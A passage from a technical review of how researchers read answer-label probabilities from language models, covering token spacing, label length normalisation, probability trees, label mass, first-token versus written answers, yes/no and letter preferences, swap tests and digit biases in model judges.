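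Models do represent the difference between synonyms and opposites in their internal activations. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of three models to recognise how two words are related. On the largest, Llama 3.1 8B, the best accuracy was 98% for opposites and 74% for synonyms. These classifiers learned from labelled word pairs and could use any direction in the activations, whereas the cosine between two embeddings is a single number that can't measure sameness and opposition separately.

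Semantic Softmax can make two kinds of error when words with opposite meanings have similar embeddings. If the labels are " good" and " terrible" and the embedding of " bad" is close to that of " good", the method adds the probability of " bad" to " good", which may flip the answer. If the embeddings of the two labels are close, each label receives part of the other's probability. In the example of joy and sadness, ignoring the synonyms, a similarity of 0.84 between the two labels would lower the result for joy from 0.83 to 0.72.

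That second kind of error would look like an improvement. Leakage between two labels pulls every result towards 0.5, and making an overconfident model less confident lowers its ECE, whether or not the method found any synonyms. The choice of comments makes this harder to detect. Where raters disagree, their average toxicity score is near the middle of the scale, so a result that moves towards the middle usually gets closer to the human score. The result moved closer to 0.5 for 18 of the 20 example comments in the paper.

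Leakage can't be the whole explanation. Equal leakage in both directions preserves the order of the cases and so leaves AUROC unchanged, but Qwen's AUROC on Civil Comments rose from 0.784 to 0.882. Equal leakage also never moves a score across 0.5 or further from it, yet two of the 20 comments crossed 0.5 and another two moved away from it. Badhe and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly organised embedding space could add noise, but they don't mention opposites in their stated limitations. A list of the tokens that passed the threshold for each label would show how many are synonyms. A comparison with temperature scaling, which lowers confidence without using neighbours, would also help.

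## Which strings are counted as the answer

Researchers who choose "Yes" and "No" as answer words still have to decide which probabilities to read. The same word can appear with different spacing and capitals, labels differ in length, and many replies begin with a word that isn't an answer. How researchers handle each case can change accuracy, calibration and even which model ranks first.

### Spaces and capital letters

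Multiple-choice prompts commonly end with "Answer:", after which the model should produce a letter. The label to score is "D" if the prompt includes the space after the colon, and " D", a single token that contains the space, if the prompt stops at the colon. In Llama 3.1's vocabulary, "D" is entry 35 and " D" is entry 423.

*Mind the Gap* (2025) explains the case for each convention. The plain "D" is the same token as in the prompt's list of options, where a line might read "D. Oxide". A tokeniser produces the token " D", with a leading space, from the finished text "Answer: D". Published studies use both, and Hugging Face's evaluation program, Lighteval, treats the space differently from one dataset to another.

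The paper compared the two conventions on 15 open models. On MMLU, every model was more accurate with " D", and the difference was statistically significant for 13 of them. Most of the gains were small, between 0.1 and 2.5 points with a median of 0.7, but they were enough to change which model ranked first, as the table shows for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | ECE, "D" | ECE, " D" |
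|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5% | 63.9% | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.3% | 58.0% | 0.074 | 0.017 |
| Gemma 3 4B Instruct | 57.4% | 57.8% | 0.203 | 0.204 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.3% | 82.6% | 0.039 | 0.049 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.9% | 83.2% | 0.011 | 0.007 |

The paper's headline figure of 11 points comes from one model on another test, Qwen 2.5 72B on HellaSwag. Its headline calibration result, an ECE up to four times lower, comes from Gemma 3 4B. The ECE of Llama 3.1 8B fell by a factor of five, though it started lower. ECE rose in three models, and the instruction-tuned Gemma was badly calibrated with either token, so changing the spacing does not fix serious overconfidence.

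With numbered options, the two conventions gave identical results because Llama 3.1 splits " 1" into a space and "1", so both produce the same tokens. With letters, the gain remained when the prompt included five solved examples. When the model reasoned before answering, the accuracy gain was no longer significant, but ECE still fell from 0.064 to 0.038.

A likely explanation is that a prompt ending in a space is unusual text for the model, because tokenisers normally attach a space to the word after it. If so, the damage comes from the prompt rather than the label, but the experiment changes both at once. Either way, the practical advice is to end the prompt at the colon and score the letter together with the space before it.

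With the prompt fixed, a researcher can also count several spellings of an answer together. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, asked models whether their own answers were correct. They read "True" and "true", each with and without a leading space, and did the same for "False". Instead of adding the probabilities, they took the largest logit on each side:

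$$\delta_{\max} = \max_{t \in T} z_t - \max_{f \in F} z_f, \qquad \delta_{\text{sum}} = \log \sum_{t \in T} e^{z_t} - \log \sum_{f \in F} e^{z_f}$$

Here $T$ and $F$ are the two sets of spellings, and $\delta_{\text{sum}}$ is the ordinary log-odds from adding. A sum of $k$ positive terms is between one and $k$ times its largest term, so each logarithm in $\delta_{\text{sum}}$ exceeds the corresponding largest logit by between 0 and $\log k$. The two log-odds can therefore differ by at most $\log k$, which is 1.39 for four spellings. In that case, the two rules can give different verdicts only when the largest logits give a renormalised probability between 0.20 and 0.80.

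Within that range, the two rules can favor different answers. Suppose the spellings of "True" have probabilities 0.20, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and those of "False" have 0.25, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. Using the largest logit for each word gives "True" a score of 0.20/0.45, or 0.44, while using the sums gives it 0.40/0.70, or 0.57. The sum is easier to defend, because it is the probability that the reply begins with "True" in any of the listed spellings. The maximum has the practical advantage of not changing if a token is listed twice by mistake. The choice hardly matters for confident models. On one question set, Qwen3-8B's median score for "True" was 1.000, so the two rules must give the same verdict for at least half of its answers.

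When a model can express a label at several places in a reply, summing over spellings at one position is not enough. LLaMA Guard, a safety classifier, writes "unsafe" followed by the codes of the rules that a text violates, such as S1 and S3. Praharaj and Kasundra (2025), in *Token-Level Marginalization for Multi-Label LLM Classifiers*, search through the likely continuations and add up the probability of every path that reaches a given code. Compared with reading each code's probability where the model wrote it, this raised AUROC for LLaMA Guard 3 from 0.777 to 0.906 on synthetic texts and from 0.640 to 0.805 on BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Part of the gain may arise because a single reply gives no probability for codes the model didn't write, so reading from it can't rank those categories, whereas the search gives most of them a score.

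### Why long labels lose

Reading the probability of one token is safe only if that token contains the whole label. "True" and "False" are single tokens in all ten tokenisers that Yeom and colleagues examined. For French, Japanese, Korean and Hindi, at least one word of the translated pair takes several tokens in at least eight of the ten. In nine tokenisers, the first token of a French label is a single letter, so its probability would also include other words that the model might start with that token. The researchers therefore kept the English labels even when the instruction was in another language.

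Scoring every token avoids this problem but puts long labels at a disadvantage. For example, a dataset of questions posted on Yahoo includes the topics "Sports" and "Business & Finance". Suppose that, for a question about starting a company, the model gives "Sports" a probability of 0.10 and "Business" 0.15. It then gives "&" 0.60 after "Business", and "Finance" 0.95 after "&". The long label scores 0.15 × 0.60 × 0.95, or about 0.086, which is less than the 0.10 for "Sports", even though "Business" was the more probable first word. This happens because the model gives some probability to other continuations of "Business", while "Sports" has no later tokens that could lower its score.

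Correcting for the number of tokens means taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the $n$th root of their product for a label of $n$ tokens. "Business & Finance" then scores the cube root of 0.086, or 0.44, and wins easily. But this correction can also make the wrong label win. Suppose that for a question about football, "Sports" has probability 0.30 and "Business" only 0.05, with the later tokens as before. The long label still scores 0.31, which beats the 0.30 for "Sports", because its two predictable later tokens offset the improbable first one.

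Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, correct for this by comparing each geometric mean with its value for an input that says nothing. Their method, normalised contextual calibration (NCC), averages that value over five inputs, including an empty string, "N/A" and "Lorem ipsum". With a single such input $x_\varnothing$, the score simplifies to

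$$\text{NCC}(y) = \left( \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_\varnothing)} \right)^{1/n}$$

If the empty input gives "Sports" a probability of 0.12 and "Business & Finance" a geometric mean of 0.31, the results for the two questions are as follows.

| Score | Football: Sports | Football: Business & Finance | Company: Sports | Company: Business & Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.30 | 0.029 | 0.10 | 0.086 |
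| Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| NCC | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 1.4 |

In this example, only NCC gets both questions right. The fraction inside the brackets is the same kind of ratio that Holtzman and colleagues used against surface-form competition, and the root makes it usable for labels of unequal length. Suppose any real question doubles the probability of each token of any label, compared with an empty input. Without the root, a one-token label's score would double and a five-token label's score would be multiplied by 32, regardless of the question. In the experiments, contextual calibration of whole labels without the root failed in this way, with a macro-F1 of 0.1 out of 100 on a dataset where plain products scored 37.8.

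That dataset was Banking77, which sorts customers' messages to a bank into 77 categories, and NCC raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on it to 59.5. Across eight datasets, the same model averaged 54.2 with products, 54.7 with geometric means and 63.5 with NCC. Correcting for length alone therefore added only 0.5 points, and the larger gain came from combining it with the empty-input comparison.

NCC did worse than plain products on AG News (78.0 against 83.8) and SST-5 (38.2 against 42.3), a set of film reviews with five grades. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that these tasks have only four or five labels, so the five solved examples in the prompt already covered them all. The root may also contribute. AG News has three one-token labels and one three-token label, "Sci/Tech". If a question makes "Sci" eight times as probable and the other two tokens were almost certain anyway, the cube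 root reduces the factor of eight to two. A one-token label that became three times as probable then scores higher.

### Labels that begin with the same word

SST-5 also shows why the first token can be useless even for short labels. Two of its grades are "very positive" and "very negative", which are opposites with the same first token. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, handle such labels with a probability tree. Each branch of the tree is a token that could come next in at least one label. At every step, the method renormalises over the available branches, and it multiplies the results along the path to each label:

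$$\hat{p}(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})}{\sum_{c \in C_i} p(c \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})}$$

$C_i$ is the set of tokens that some label allows at step $i$. If $C_i$ contains only one token, the fraction equals 1, so predictable endings neither raise nor lower a label's score.

Suppose the model starts its answer with "very" with probability 0.40, "positive" with 0.20, and "neutral" and "negative" with 0.10 each. After "very", it gives "positive" 0.30 and "negative" 0.10, with the rest on words like "good". In the tree, "very" gets 0.40/0.80, or 0.50, and "positive" gets three quarters of that, so "very positive" has 0.375 and "positive" has 0.25. Multiplying the original probabilities instead gives "very positive" 0.12, which is less than the 0.20 for "positive". The rankings differ because the two methods treat the 0.60 that the model placed on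 other words after "very" differently. The product discards it, while the tree divides it between "very positive" and "very negative", which assumes those other words would have split in the same ratio.

The disagreement was negligible in practice. Cook and Song tested 11 open models on five datasets with 3 to 151 labels, and the models answered without reasoning first. The table's averages exclude the two smallest Llama models. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates correct from wrong answers.

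| Scoring rule | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product over all tokens | 72.3% | 0.764 | 0.223 |
| Geometric mean over all tokens | 72.3% | 0.759 | 0.213 |
| Geometric mean over branching tokens only | 72.3% | 0.754 | 0.185 |
| Probability tree | 72.3% | 0.763 | 0.223 |
| Letters in place of the labels | 66.7% | 0.758 | 0.256 |

Replacing the labels with letters, which makes every label one token long, was the only change that lowered accuracy, and it made the ranking of answers only slightly worse. Counting only the tokens where labels diverge reduces the number of steps the model has to evaluate by 96% on Banking77 and by 92% on CLINC150, a similar dataset with 151 labels.

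Length made no difference here, but NCC improved scores on Banking77 by more than 20 points. The difference in prompts probably explains this. Cook and Song list the permitted labels in the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense do not, which leaves the wording of most of the 77 categories unspecified. When a prompt lists the labels, a capable model places nearly all its probability on them at each step. The denominators in the tree are then close to 1, so the tree reduces to a product.

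One of Cook and Song's checks supports this explanation. They compared the answers a model wrote freely with those it gave when forced to follow the tree. For the eight largest models, forcing changed no more than 0.4% of answers on any dataset from right to wrong, or from wrong to right. For the smallest, Llama 3.2 1B, forcing changed 11.6% of the Banking77 answers from right to wrong, and accuracy was 22.0% when scored with products and 18.2% with geometric means. The comparison between the two papers is still indirect, because Cook and Song also used newer models with instruction tuning.

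### When little probability falls on the labels

Renormalising hides the label mass. Raw probabilities of 0.03 for " Yes" and 0.01 for " No" renormalise to 0.75 for " Yes", the same figure as raw probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The first result is far more fragile, because counting one overlooked spelling of "No" with probability 0.03 would reverse it. This is the main reason to report label mass beside the renormalised figure.

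Yeom and colleagues found what is probably an extreme case with Qwen3-8B, which has a mode in which it writes out its reasoning before it replies. They usually switched this mode off. When they switched it on but still read the probabilities of "True" and "False" at the first position, the median score for "True" fell from 1.000 to 0.516 and AUROC fell from 0.862 to 0.572, close to chance, even though the answers being judged were the same. In this mode the model normally opens with reasoning rather than a verdict, so both labels were presumably very improbable and the split between them meant little. A label mass close to zero would have revealed this. ECE nevertheless improved from 0.236 to 0.143, because scores near 0.5 are well calibrated for a model that is right about half the time.

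Researchers also disagree about whether the model's confidence is the raw or the renormalised probability of the chosen label. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) computed expected calibration error (ECE) both ways for five small instruction-tuned models, on five datasets with five prompts each. Over the 125 combinations, the two ECE values differed by 0.149 on average. The difference exceeded 0.05 in 54% of combinations and 0.20 in 24%.

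The gap between raw and renormalised ECE was largest for Mistral 7B on film reviews, where ECE was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with renormalised ones. The model must have given very low raw probabilities to answers that were mostly right. Renormalising can only raise confidence, so ECE would have stayed high if the model had been highly confident and mostly wrong. The raw figure therefore makes Mistral look severely underconfident, when in fact it usually began its reply with a word that wasn't counted as an answer. Across prompt styles, the average gap was largest for prompts with three solved examples, at 0.247, and smallest for prompts that put the instruction before the question, at 0.085.

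Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend the renormalised probability for comparisons between papers. This is right when the evaluation picks the most probable label and scores it, because the confidence should then apply to a choice among the labels alone. If a system treats any reply without a label as a failure, the raw probability is closer to what its users experience. Papers can cover both cases by reporting the renormalised probability and the label mass for each question, since readers can multiply the two to get the raw probability.

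### Whether the first token predicts the written answer

When label mass is low, the model will usually write something other than a label first. This is no problem if the answer it then gives, as in "Sure! The answer is B", matches the most probable letter at the first position, but in 2024 the two often differed.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, told six chat models to answer with only a single letter. They compared the most probable letter at the first position with the option chosen in the full reply, which a trained classifier identified. On MMLU, the two differed for 51.4% of questions with Llama 2 7B, 35.3% with the 13B version, 13.2% with the 70B version, and 9% to 15% with three Mistral models. The written answers were more accurate for all six models, by 6 points for Llama 2 7B (41.0% against 34.9%) and by less than 1 point for the Mistral models.

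On survey questions about public issues, the first-token choice and the written answer disagreed 66.2% of the time for Llama 2 7B, partly because the model refused to answer many of the questions. A first-token readout always returns a letter, even when the model refuses. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's moral scenarios subject, but the first-token method scored it as if it had answered.

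An example of the answer format in the prompt could skew the most probable first letter toward the letter in the example. When the researchers showed Llama 2 70B a template that ended in "Answer: C", the most probable first letter was C for about 85% of the survey questions, even though they had shuffled the options. With an instruction to start with a single letter, it was C for 32%. The answers the model wrote after seeing the template were spread much more evenly over the options.

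In a follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that Gemma 7B's first-token answer differed from its written answer 56.8% of the time. Its accuracy on MMLU was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by written answer. The model usually began by repeating the word "Answer:". Reading the letter at the third token instead, where the model was about to write it, made the answers slightly more consistent when the researchers reworded the questions, but still less consistent than the written answers.

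These rates describe models from 2023 and early 2024. The near-perfect agreement between free and forced answers in Cook and Song's larger models suggests that the mismatch has mostly disappeared for current models that reply without reasoning and have seen the labels in the prompt. It returns when the model reasons first. Karmakar and Chatterjee asked their five models to think step by step on the harder part of the ARC science test. When a program looked for the answer at the start of each reply, the models' average accuracy was 14.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Their average with other prompts was 79.6%. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" raised the step-by-step average to 75.5%. Adding "Final answer:" after the reasoning and making the model choose a letter raised it to 80.8%.

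That last method is also a label readout, but taken later in the text. *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models* (Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua, 2026) compares earlier and later readouts in models that predict whether a shop's customer will respond to an offer. The scored readout is the renormalised probability of YES at the first token. For the generated readout, the model first writes two to four sentences of reasoning, and the researchers then read the probability of YES using the same labels and formula. The readouts differ only in the text before the label. The table gives AUROC for predicting what customers did.

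| Task and model | Scored | Generated |
|---|---|---|
| Asian grocery coupons, no special training | 0.591 | 0.613 |
| Asian grocery coupons, trained to give decisions | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Asian grocery coupons, trained to reason, then decide | 0.721 | 0.584 |
| US grocery campaigns, no special training | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| US grocery campaigns, trained on this task | 0.808 | 0.778 |

The scored readout ranked customers better in 12 of 13 comparisons, by 1.5 to 14.5 points. The paper's significance test overstates the evidence because it treats the comparisons as independent, although several share a model or a dataset. GPT-5.5 does not return token probabilities, so the researchers asked it for a number either before or after its explanation. The number given before the explanation was slightly better (0.824 against 0.810).

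The written reasoning seems to lose information. A customer's past coupon use is the best predictor of future use, and its rank correlation with the scored probabilities was 0.72. The correlation was 0.31 after the model trained to reason had written its explanation. Only 17% of the explanations mentioned past coupon use, and many gave a plausible story about prices instead.

The retail and 2024 studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they appear to. In 2024, the first token was a poor guide because the models were about to write something else there, and the researchers judged each readout by its single chosen answer. The retail models were told to reply with exactly YES or NO, and the researchers measured ranking. The tasks also differ in how much reasoning can add. Working through a mathematics problem can produce an answer that the model could not give immediately,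 while a short story about a shopper adds no facts to the purchase history in the prompt. The retail results are therefore a weak guide to tasks where the model needs to reason to reach the answer.

The scored readout also gave probabilities that were much too high, an error that AUROC doesn't measure. For the model trained to give decisions, the average probability of YES on the grocery coupons was 0.759, although only 19.9% of the customers used their coupon. The Brier score was 0.469, compared with 0.219 for the generated readout and 0.149 when the model stated a percentage. Predicting 19.9% for every customer would have scored 0.159. The error could come from a bias toward the word YES or from overestimating how many customers use coupons, and the probabilities alone can't show which.

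## Preferences for particular answer words, letters and digits

To tell a preference for a word such as YES from a real overestimate, researchers can ask the same questions again with different labels or with the labels' meanings swapped. They can also ask questions whose correct probabilities they already know.

### A simple model of a reading

An equation helps to keep these effects apart. Let $\delta_v(x)$ be the log-odds of the positive over the negative answer to question $x$, read with label pair $v$, such as Yes/No or True/False. We can write it as a sum:

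$$\delta_v(x) = a_v\, s(x) + b_v + e_v(x)$$

The shared score $s(x)$ is the part of the support for the positive answer that is the same for every label pair. The slope $a_v$ is how much the log-odds rise when $s(x)$ rises by one. The offset $b_v$ represents label preference, as a constant that the label pair adds to the log-odds for every question. The last term, $e_v(x)$, covers any effect the labels have only on a particular question. For example, a passage that repeats the word "true" might raise the probability of "True" without making the statement more credible.

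The equation is only an analytic device. Nobody has shown that language models compute a shared score. No experiment could refute the equation, because its item-specific part can fit any pattern of readings. It describes a model usefully when the item-specific part is small compared with the rest.

Suppose Yes/No has a slope of 1 and an offset of 0, while True/False has a slope of 0.5 and an offset of −1.2. Without any item-specific part, two questions give these readings.

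| Question | Shared score | Log-odds, Yes/No | Probability of Yes | Log-odds, True/False | Probability of True |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| Second | −1.0 | −1.0 | 0.27 | −1.7 | 0.15 |

The model answers the first question "Yes" with Yes/No but "False" with True/False. The offset causes this change, since the lower slope alone would have left the probability of "True" at 0.73. The lower slope halves the difference in log-odds between the two questions. The slope and offset don't affect AUROC because they keep the questions in the same order, but an item-specific part can change that order. If it added 2.0 to the second question's log-odds with True/False, that question's probability of "True" would rise to 0.57, above the first question's 0.45.

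The offset also depends on where we put the zero of the shared score. If we added 1 to every shared score and subtracted each label pair's slope from its offset, the equation would predict the same readings. Comparing Yes/No with True/False can therefore show that one pair favours the positive answer more than the other on a set of questions, but not that either pair is free of preference.

### Yes and No, True and False

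People who answer surveys tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, which survey researchers call acquiescence bias. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested five models for this bias with questions about legal texts. Seven of the tasks were in English, one in German and one in Polish.

A neutral prompt offered two descriptions, such as "Valid" and "Void" for a contract clause. Other prompts turned the first description into a yes/no question, asking whether the clause was valid, whether the model agreed that it was valid, or whether the model disagreed. Models with acquiescence bias would accept the first description more often when asked whether they agreed. The table shows how often each model rejected the first description, out of 3,394 English items.

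| Model | Neutral choice | "Is it…?" | "Do you agree…?" | "Do you disagree…?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 479 | 1,391 | 1,115 | 2,004 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 690 | 2,088 | 1,978 | 2,660 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 409 | 996 | 837 | 1,789 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1,626 | 2,131 | 2,105 | 3,125 |
| GPT-4o | 1,265 | 2,145 | 1,977 | 1,918 |

Rejections rose by 31% to 203% in every model when the neutral choice became a yes/no question. Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. The other languages showed no such pattern. On the 755 German items, the direct yes/no question raised Mistral's rejections from 163 to 522 but lowered GPT-4o's from 623 to 472. On the 3,453 Polish items, rejections rose in four models and fell in Llama 3.1 8B, from 1,892 to 1,334.

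The last column of the table counts against a lean towards the word "no". When asked "Do you disagree…?", a model rejects the description by answering "yes", and all five models did so more often than they rejected it in the neutral prompt. They also accepted it, by answering "no", less often than in the neutral prompt. Braun's percentages for this condition instead compare the number of "no" answers with the number of neutral answers that reject the description.

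The "agree" and "disagree" questions also allow a more direct check for a preference between "yes" and "no". A consistent model with no such preference would say "no" to exactly one of the two questions about each text, so "no" would make up half its answers. "No" makes up 51% of GPT-4o's answers and between 35% and 40% of the other four models', so by this measure those four lean towards "yes". A model that sometimes misreads "disagree" would also depart from one half, so a preference for "yes" isn't the only possible explanation.

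The English results show that the yes/no questions produced more rejections than the neutral ones. The neutral labels have offsets too, and the models may have favoured the first description in the neutral questions. The direct yes/no question raised both correct and incorrect rejections in every model, as a change of offset would. Braun used only legal texts and one prompt per condition.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) balances the meanings of "yes" and "no" more carefully. It tests 29 models on inferences with words such as "probably" and "might". One item states that Savir will probably be at a party and asks whether it is true that he might be there. The right answer is "yes", and it becomes "no" when the prompt asks whether this is false. Other items use invalid inferences, such as from "might" to "probably",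 so the right answers to both questions are reversed.

The measure of bias is accuracy on items where "yes" is right minus accuracy on items where "no" is right, with valid and invalid inferences weighted equally. The score is +1 for a model that always answers "yes" and −1 for one that always answers "no". A model that accepts every inference scores zero, because it answers "yes" when asked whether a conclusion is true and "no" when asked whether it is false. The design separates a preference for a word from a tendency to accept conclusions, which Braun's comparison with the neutral prompt can't do.

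Fifteen models were biased towards "yes" and fourteen towards "no". The direction varied even within the Qwen 3 family, where the bias was +0.84 (towards "yes") at 0.6 billion parameters, −0.57 (towards "no") at 4 billion, +0.28 at 8 billion and −0.39 at 14 billion. The 4-billion model was restricted to the two words because it often gave neither without that restriction. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly biased towards "yes", at +0.10, and Claude Opus 4.7 towards "no", at −0.25.

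Average accuracy can hide an extreme preference for one answer. The smallest Qwen 3 model was right on 54.8% of all items, but it said "yes" to nearly every "is it true" type of question. On these questions, it was right for 99.7% of valid inferences and 3.0% of invalid ones. Hasan and colleagues therefore also report the lower of the two accuracies on valid and invalid inferences. Only 9 of the 29 models exceeded 50% on this measure, and the best, Gemma 4 31B, reached 67.5%.

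These biases were measured from written answers, so they don't give the offset in log-odds. An offset changes a written answer only if the rest of the log-odds is smaller and has the opposite sign. A model that is usually confident can therefore have a large offset and still show little bias. The researchers also switched off reasoning before the answer wherever they could.

The preference can also change with the wording. When the question began "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that", Sonnet 4.6 answered "yes" 23.5% of the time. When "not correct" and "not valid" replaced "incorrect" and "invalid", it answered "yes" 84.5% of the time, though the right answers were the same. Hasan and colleagues point out that "Is it not correct that…?" can sound like a request for agreement, so part of this change may come from a different reading of the question. Even so, a single figure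 for a model's yes/no preference would be misleading.

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (Song, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports a late-2024 test in which OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had to judge whether proposed answers to 300 school mathematics problems were right. The researchers varied the wording of the task, phrasing it as a question or as a statement, with or without an instruction to solve the problem first.

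| Prompt | Accuracy, True/False | Accuracy, Yes/No |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| Statement | 77.0% | 62.0% |
| Question, solve first | 80.3% | 80.0% |
| Statement, solve first | 82.3% | 87.7% |

The True/False figures match those that Song and colleagues report elsewhere for problems with a correct proposed answer, so the comparison seems to cover only those problems. If so, the 27-point drop means that GPT-3.5 rejected correct answers more often with "No" than with "False". A preference for the word "No" would cause this drop without making the model worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Showing a real loss of ability would require the same comparison on wrong proposed answers, where GPT-3.5 scored 96.7% with the True/False question.

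Telling GPT-3.5 to solve the problem first removed the drop. In the equation, a worked solution probably moves the shared score so far from zero that the offset seldom decides the answer. This is somewhat reassuring for evaluations that let a model reason first, though GPT-3.5 is an old model.

### Letters and the swap test

A prompt can list the answers as "A. True" and "B. False", or as "A. False" and "B. True", without changing the rest of the text. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, used this swap to measure how much the probabilities read from a model depend on the letters. The renormalised probability of the same answer, "true" or "false", changed on average by 23.2 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 19.7 for Llama 3.1 8B, 5.6 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.0 for Gemma 2 9B.

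Let $b$ now be the preference for A over B in log-odds, and let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the log-odds of "true" over "false" when A and B, respectively, stand for "true". If the slope is the same both times, the preference raises the first reading and lowers the second:

$$\delta_1 = a\,s + b + e_1, \qquad \delta_2 = a\,s - b + e_2$$

Half their sum and half their difference separate the answer from the preference:

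$$\frac{\delta_1 + \delta_2}{2} = a\,s + \frac{e_1 + e_2}{2}, \qquad \frac{\delta_1 - \delta_2}{2} = b + \frac{e_1 - e_2}{2}$$

Suppose a model assigns a statement a probability of 0.90 of being true when A means "true" and 0.60 when B means "true". The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Their average is 1.30, which corresponds to a probability of 0.79, and half their difference is 0.90. Averaging the two probabilities would give 0.75.

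On a single question, the 0.90 could be an offset or an item-specific effect. Averaging the half-differences over many questions estimates the offset, because item-specific effects in different directions largely cancel. Plaud and colleagues averaged the size of each change in probability and ignored its direction, so a model that prefers A on every question could have the same figure as one that prefers A on half the questions and B on the other half. Their figures measure how sensitive each model is to the swap, but not how much of that sensitivity comes from a constant preference.

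The four models' offsets could be more alike than the changes in probability suggest, even though Qwen's figure is small. Plaud and colleagues note that Qwen's probabilities lie close to 0 or 1, where the same offset changes a probability much less. If the average log-odds in the example were 4.60 instead of 1.30, an offset of 0.90 would give readings of 0.996 and 0.976, a difference of 2 points, compared with 30 points for the original readings.

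Because A always comes first in the list, the swap also moves "true" from the first option to the second. The measured preference therefore combines the letter with its position. Separating the two would require further prompts that list B before A, with each letter standing for each answer in turn. Averaging over the swap removes both preferences if they are constant. It doesn't remove a preference for the word "True" over "False" in the list of options, because that word stands for the same answer both times.

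To avoid running every question twice, Plaud and colleagues assign the letters at random for each question. Across a large dataset, the preference for A then favors "true" about as often as "false", so neither answer gains on average. Each individual reading still contains the error, and the example statement would still get a probability of 0.90 or 0.60, depending on how the letters were assigned.

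Random assignment can even make the ranking of questions worse, because a constant offset then raises some scores and lowers others instead of shifting them all equally. Suppose two statements have average log-odds of 1.3 and 0.5. If the offset lowers the first by 0.9 and raises the second by 0.9, their measured log-odds are 0.4 and 1.4, which reverses their order. An evaluation that needs a dependable score for each item should therefore run both versions of the prompt and average the results.

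A swap test is possible even when a company hides its model's probabilities. Some interfaces let users add a constant to a chosen token's logit before the model picks its next token. Adding a constant to the logit of A raises the log-odds of A over B by that constant, so users can calculate the original log-odds from the constant at which the written answer switches. Plaud and colleagues use this feature to test whether a probability is above a chosen threshold. They checked the method on 4,000 queries to the four open models, and the written letter agreed with the probabilities every time.

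They also added 50 to the logits of both letters to prevent other replies. This doesn't change the log-odds between A and B, because the two constants cancel. But it raises the label mass almost to one, so a researcher who sees only the resulting answers can't tell whether the model would otherwise have written either letter.

### Digits in model judges

A judge that awards marks has several labels at once, usually the digits of a scale. Taking the most probable digit gives many texts the same mark, so researchers often compute a weighted average instead. Each digit counts in proportion to its renormalised probability:

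$$\hat{y} = \sum_{y} q(y)\, y$$

Suppose a judge gives the marks 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20. The score is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.60 + 1.80 + 1.00 = 3.65. A second text whose most probable mark is also 4 can now get a different score.

Any preference the judge has for particular digits also affects the average. If a preference for 5 doubles its probability relative to the other marks, the score rises from 3.65 to 3.88, although 4 is still the most probable mark. Unlike an offset between two labels, a digit preference can also change the order of the texts. For example, a judge might put all its probability on 3 for one text, and 0.55 on 1 and 0.45 on 5 for another. The scores are 3.00 and 2.80. If the probability of 5 doubles relative to the rest, the second text scores 3.48 and overtakes the first. Digit preferences can therefore distort an evaluation even if it reports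 only rank correlations with human marks.

In *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) looked for such preferences by asking five open models for a random whole number, unrelated to any text, within the range of a marking scale. They renormalised the probabilities of the permitted digits and averaged them over ten wordings of the request. A model without a preference would give every permitted digit the same probability.

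Each model favoured some numbers over others. Llama 3.1 8B and Prometheus 7B, a model trained for judging, favoured the highest numbers. Gemma 2 9B favoured both ends of the range. Qwen 2.5 14B and Mistral 7B tended to choose 1, but their preferences changed when the range was 1 to 5 instead of starting at 0. Adding a description of a marking task to the request also changed the preferences considerably. Methods that estimate an offset and subtract it may therefore subtract the wrong amount if the offset was measured on a different task or scale.

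It is also unclear how well a model's choice of random numbers predicts its marks as a judge. When the same five models marked the helpfulness of replies from 0 to 4, four of them gave most replies a 3, although the random-number test had found little preference for 3. The most common human mark was 4. Asato and colleagues attribute the poor marking to the models' limited ability. A judge may also avoid the highest mark for reasons that don't apply to picking a random number, such as an expectation that few replies are perfect.

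### Reversed scales and the choice of scale

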